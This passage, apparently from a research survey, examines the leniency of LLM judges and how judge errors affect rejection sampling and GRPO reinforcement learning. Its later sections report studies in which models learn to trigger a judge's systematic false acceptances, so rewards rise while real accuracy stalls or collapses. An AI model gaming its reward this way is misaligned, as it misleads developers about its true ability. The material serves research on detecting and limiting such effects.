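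*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) shows how far the wording of a rule can move a judge's threshold. Replacing a strict safety rule with a more lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model. At least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". Many were in cases the study had classed as clear, so a lenient rule can affect more than borderline answers.

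Earlier text in the same conversation also affects a judge's verdicts. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) placed an episode of finding and repairing an error before the new judgement. This reduced false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable gain in discrimination. Starting a new conversation for each answer is an easy way to avoid such shifts.

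### Checking, solving and reasoning

Asking a judge to list errors before giving its verdict does not guarantee high specificity. The very lenient judges in Jain and colleagues' study had to list the student's mistakes before classifying the feedback. The researchers did not test a prompt without this step, so their results can't show whether it helped.

The clinical study did compare instructions, asking judges to give an overall assessment, examine each step for errors, or follow a safety checklist. With the same evidence, changing the instruction changed discrimination by at most 0.10, while changing the evidence had a much larger effect. The table covers only judges told to examine each step. Its shares of faults caught are approximate because they are calculated from the reported discrimination scores and the overall false-alarm rates.

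| What the judge sees | Correct records accepted | Faults caught, final answer unchanged | Faults caught, final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 46% | 53% | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 61% | 85% | 55% |
| Also the replies from the health records system | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 94% | 87% | 65% |

The replies from the records system raised both the judge's recall and its specificity, so they helped it tell right answers from wrong ones rather than only shifting its threshold for accepting an answer. The agent's own reasoning added almost nothing and made misreported values harder to catch.

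A judge can find an error and still accept the answer. The study reviewed 40 explanations for accepting a record, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's data. A script could reject any answer for which the judge reports a material error, but the study did not test this.

Withholding the answering model's reasoning can make a judge stricter. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B had a recall of 99% and a specificity of 9% when it saw the reasoning. Without the reasoning, its recall fell to 76% and its specificity rose to 43%. J rose from 0.08 to 0.19, but d′ fell from about 1.0 to 0.5, so the evidence for better discrimination is mixed. Specificity hardly changed for the larger Qwen3-32B, from 10% with the reasoning to 13% without it.

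A judge can be more lenient when it solves the problem again than when it checks the answer by other means. *S²R* (2025) compared the two methods using three small models that checked their own answers to mathematics problems.

| Model | Recall, solving again | Specificity, solving again | J | Recall, checking | Specificity, checking | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
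| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

With checking, specificity rose for all three models, but recall fell by 8 to 14 points. J rose slightly for two models and fell sharply for Qwen2. S²R suggests that a model's second solution follows its first too closely. A judge that solved the problem before seeing the answer might avoid this, but someone still needs to test that approach by measuring recall and specificity with and without the extra step.

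The effect of built-in reasoning varies. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), switching it on raised Qwen3-32B's J from 0.52 to 0.73 on the shortest items but made no real difference on the longest. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing reasoning changed neither accuracy nor leniency, perhaps because their judges had reference answers.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* that the small model Qwen3-4B gained 10.5 points in accuracy when it reasoned before judging, and 4.5 points when it was given seven worked examples. They also tested written marking criteria and reference answers. But their judges chose between two answers, so the results don't show whether a judge would accept fewer wrong answers when it sees them one at a time.

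### Training a judge

Developers can train a model to judge answers, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes. The model receives a question and a proposed answer, gives a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the true label. If 92.5% of the training answers were correct, a model could earn 92.5% of the possible reward by accepting everything, so training needs either enough wrong answers or a larger reward for rejecting them.

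*S²R* reports that rewarding a model for correct final answers raised both the share of its own errors that it caught and its overall accuracy as a judge. Gains in both are more encouraging than a rise in specificity alone. However, training also changed the answers that the model was judging, and the study does not report recall on correct answers before and after training. A fairer test would have both versions of the model judge the same answers.

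Specialised judges can also become too strict, as the mathematics model AceMath-7B-RM did. Gupta and Joshi report that such judges are more accurate than general models but miss valid variants of the correct answer.

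## What happens when a biased judge selects or trains models?

Developers also use a judge's verdicts to choose which of a model's answers to keep, and to reward a model during training. A judge that accepts everything is useless for both. A lenient judge can still help, but how much it helps depends on whether it selects answers or trains a model, and on whether the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

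### Sampling until the judge accepts

In rejection sampling, an answering model keeps trying a question until the judge accepts an answer. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *a*. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *a* × recall, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *a*) × (1 − specificity). Sampling stops at the first acceptance, so the final answer is correct with probability

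*a* × recall / [*a* × recall + (1 − *a*) × (1 − specificity)].

This is the judge's precision on that model's answers. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of a judge by its verifier gain, which is this precision minus the model's own accuracy.

The example judge has a recall of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25. If the model is right half the time, the judge's precision is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.375), or 56.1%, a gain of about 6 points over the model's accuracy. If the model is right 92.5% of the time, precision is 94.0% and the gain is only 1.5 points. A judge that accepts everything always keeps the first attempt, so its gain is zero.

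Selection multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by recall / (1 − specificity). This factor is only 1.28 for the example judge, but it can be much higher for a strict judge with the same J, as the table shows.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | J | Gain, model right 50% of the time | Average attempts | Gain, model right 92.5% of the time | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
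| Always accepts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Example judge | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 6.1 points | 1.2 | 1.5 points | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on code feedback | 0.838 | 0.535 | 0.37 | 14.3 points | 1.5 | 3.2 points | 1.2 |
| Strict judge | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 36.2 points | 6.9 | 6.2 points | 4.3 |

The strict judge rejects three-quarters of the correct answers, but a false rejection only leads to another attempt, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result, that the accuracy resampling can reach depends on the part of the judge's ROC curve where the false acceptance rate is close to zero.

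Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on 144 pairs of models, with each of 12 models answering problems and each of the same 12 judging the answers. The answering model had up to ten attempts per problem, and if the judge rejected all ten, the researchers kept the last. Pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more. The correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited attempts. For a model that is right half the time, the strict judge in the table would raise accuracy by about 10 points with three attempts, 27 with ten and 36 with unlimited attempts.

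A strong correlation makes verifier gain useful for comparing pairs, but verifier gain can still overstate the improvement from rejection sampling. This is because Lu and colleagues calculate precision over a whole dataset, while rejection sampling works on one question at a time. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so the example judge's verifier gain is 6 points, but resampling each question would add only about 2 points. If the model always solved half the questions and never solved the others, resampling would add nothing.

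Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families, which fits the leniency towards related models described earlier. But part of the difference is because weaker models' answers leave more room for improvement. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from judging its own answers.

### How verdicts become rewards

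In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. The checker may be a program or a judge. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The algorithm then calculates

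advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the judge accepts all four, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything has this effect on every question.

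A lenient judge wastes some of the training in the same way. If a model is right half the time and writes eight answers per question, the example judge will accept all eight for 29% of questions. A perfect judge would give eight identical rewards for fewer than 1% of questions.

### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Suppose the judge's errors are random, so that it accepts every correct answer with the same probability (recall) and every wrong answer with the same probability (1 − specificity). The average reward is then equal to recall for a correct answer and 1 − specificity for a wrong one, so the difference between them is J. With a perfect judge, the difference would be 1. Subtracting the group average removes whatever correct and wrong answers earn in common, so on average the learning signal is J times as large as it would be with a perfect judge. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues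 (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that this is exact for a version of the algorithm that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For standard GRPO with large groups, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers of

J / √[acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate)].

The square root changes the size of the signal but not its direction. Correct answers become more probable if J is positive, and wrong answers become more probable if J is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts.

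El Mansouri and colleagues try to undo the shrinkage by applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to each reward. If they use the same recall and specificity for all answers, the correction multiplies every difference between rewards by 1/J. This makes the updates larger but adds no information about which answers are correct. Larger updates can still help when developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In four tests on school mathematics with real reward models as judges, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. Standard GRPO needs a further adjustment because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel the correction.

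### Training at positive, zero and negative J

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran tests on each program and flipped some of the results at random to imitate judges with different error rates. The table shows the share of 594 separate problems that the model solved on its first attempt after training, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

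| J | Recall | Specificity | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. It also improved slightly when J was zero, which shows that J was not the only influence. The model lost nearly all of its ability even when J was only slightly negative.

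According to the theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect judge, and a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many training steps. The experiment was too short to confirm this, because it stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models with noisier rewards were still behind.

The prediction also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy no matter how long training lasts. Rad and colleagues reach a compatible result, that the final accuracy depends on J. Gupta and Joshi use this difference in assumptions to reconcile the two papers.

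### Do false acceptances cost more than false rejections?

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, the judge that made only false rejections produced a model that solved 16.0% of the problems, and the judge that made only false acceptances produced one that solved 14.6%. Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are often more damaging, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the finding, but the evidence is a gap of 1.4 points at one value of J with one small model.

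The gap may also depend on the model's starting accuracy. If the model answers a question correctly 13% of the time, the judge with only false rejections accepts about 4% of its answers, and the judge with only false acceptances accepts 74%. With groups of eight answers, the first judge's learning signal is about 1.25 times as strong as the second's. The two signals are equal at 50% accuracy, and above that the second judge's is stronger. A lenient judge should therefore train a model better if the model already gets most answers right, provided the judge's errors are random.

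In Rad and colleagues' formulas, the error remaining late in training falls with the inverse square of training time if the judge makes no false rejections, but only with the inverse of training time if it makes some. They present this as support for their experimental result, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a larger set of experiments with 25 combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates. In each group of answers, one random draw determined whether all correct answers were rejected, and another determined whether all wrong answers were accepted. If only one of these happened, every answer received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from that group. If both happened, wrong answers were rewarded and correct ones were not. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability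 of either outcome, so the design can't show which error does more harm. Gupta and Joshi list Plesner and colleagues among those who advise developers to put precision first, but the three researchers say their results do not support a general preference.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and reversed the test results for whole groups of answers at random. When they reversed up to 20% of groups (J is 0.6 at 20%), the average score stayed within 1 point of the score from training with correct rewards. The 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than 1 point. At 30%, the loss was about 2 points. At 40%, the best score was about 8 points lower.

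Reversing whole groups is a mild error because it leaves every comparison within the other groups intact. A judge that marks answers one at a time is more likely to make separate mistakes within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual answers, the best score fell by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 for GLM4 9B. They ran this test only once or twice per model.

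Models vary greatly in how well they tolerate incorrect rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found the opposite pattern. With a judge whose recall was 0.6 and specificity 0.7, Qwen3-4B reached 24.9% instead of 52.2% on competition mathematics, while Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing. Their set-up may exaggerate the harm from random errors because it left out a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

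Some Qwen models also improve without any useful reward. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

One possible explanation is that the model had seen the test during its original training. It could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result weakens much of the evidence for tolerance, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

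### Errors that a model can learn to provoke

A model can't exploit random errors, because a wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted whatever it contains. But a real judge's errors often depend on the answer's content or style. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors systematic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They studied these errors by adding artificial faults to an exact checker for arithmetic problems, so they always knew the models' true accuracy.

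Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, even when the checker at first rejected nearly every correct answer, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. Systematic false acceptances are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger them, and training can then stall or collapse.

The usual measures, J and the error rates, do little to predict this because they describe the answers that a model writes before training, and training changes those answers. In one experiment, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. The checker was then accepting nearly every answer the model wrote, so nearly all of them earned the same reward. In another comparison, training with a checker that initially accepted fewer wrong answers led to a worse result than training with one that accepted more.

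Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from 58 studies that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. They also describe systematic errors that models could not exploit. Incomplete tests for Python programs, for example, inflated one model's training reward by 8.4 points but changed its accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2. The evidence for the general conclusion is still thin because several central results each come from a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge.

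Plesner and colleagues ran a small experiment with real judges, in which a language model predicted whether each program would pass its tests instead of the tests being run. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 it reached when trained by running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges had a recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. The score would be expected to fall if the model had learned to exploit the judge's leniency, but Plesner and colleagues do not claim that it did, because they did only one run per judge and did not test the cause directly.

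A judge may also become less reliable because the model improves. Zhou and colleagues found that specificity drops on stronger models' answers. For a judge with a recall of 0.95, that drop would cut J from 0.63 to 0.12. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has yet measured this effect directly during training. They recommend estimating the judge's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the judge's rewards.

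Using a trusted checker occasionally can also limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one on every tenth step, models that would have stalled mostly recovered. The worst cases needed the exact checker on every second step.
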